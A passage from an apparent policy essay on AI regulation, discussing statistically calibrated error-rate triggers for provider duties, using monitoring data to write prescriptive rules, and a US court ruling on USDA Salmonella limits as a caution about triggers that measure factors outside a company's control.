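Monitoring results could also trigger specific duties. For example, if a model misread more than 1 in 20,000 numbers, the provider would have to warn deployers within a week and offer a corrected version within a month. The trigger would have to allow for chance, because a model exactly at the limit would average 50 errors in a sample of one million numbers but would often make somewhat more. If the duty began at 65 errors, such a model would trigger it only about 2% of the time. The regulator would also have to set the sample and the method,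 since a provider that chose its own could avoid the duty by checking less carefully.

Over time, monitoring can give regulators the knowledge they need to write prescriptive rules. If several providers found that a particular check caught most misread numbers, a regulator could make that check compulsory for software that calculates medicine doses. Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving details that change often to whoever can update them most easily, which is usually not the legislature. If the rule had an expiry date, the regulator would have to review whether the check still worked.

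Legislators need to ensure that a trigger measures something the company controls. The US Department of Agriculture backed up its planning rules for meat plants with limits on *Salmonella*. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its powers, because the limits partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A provider could similarly object to a trigger based on errors in a deployer's product, since the deployer's instructions might have caused them. The regulator would have to test the model separately, or the law would have to settle in advance how the two companies share responsibility.
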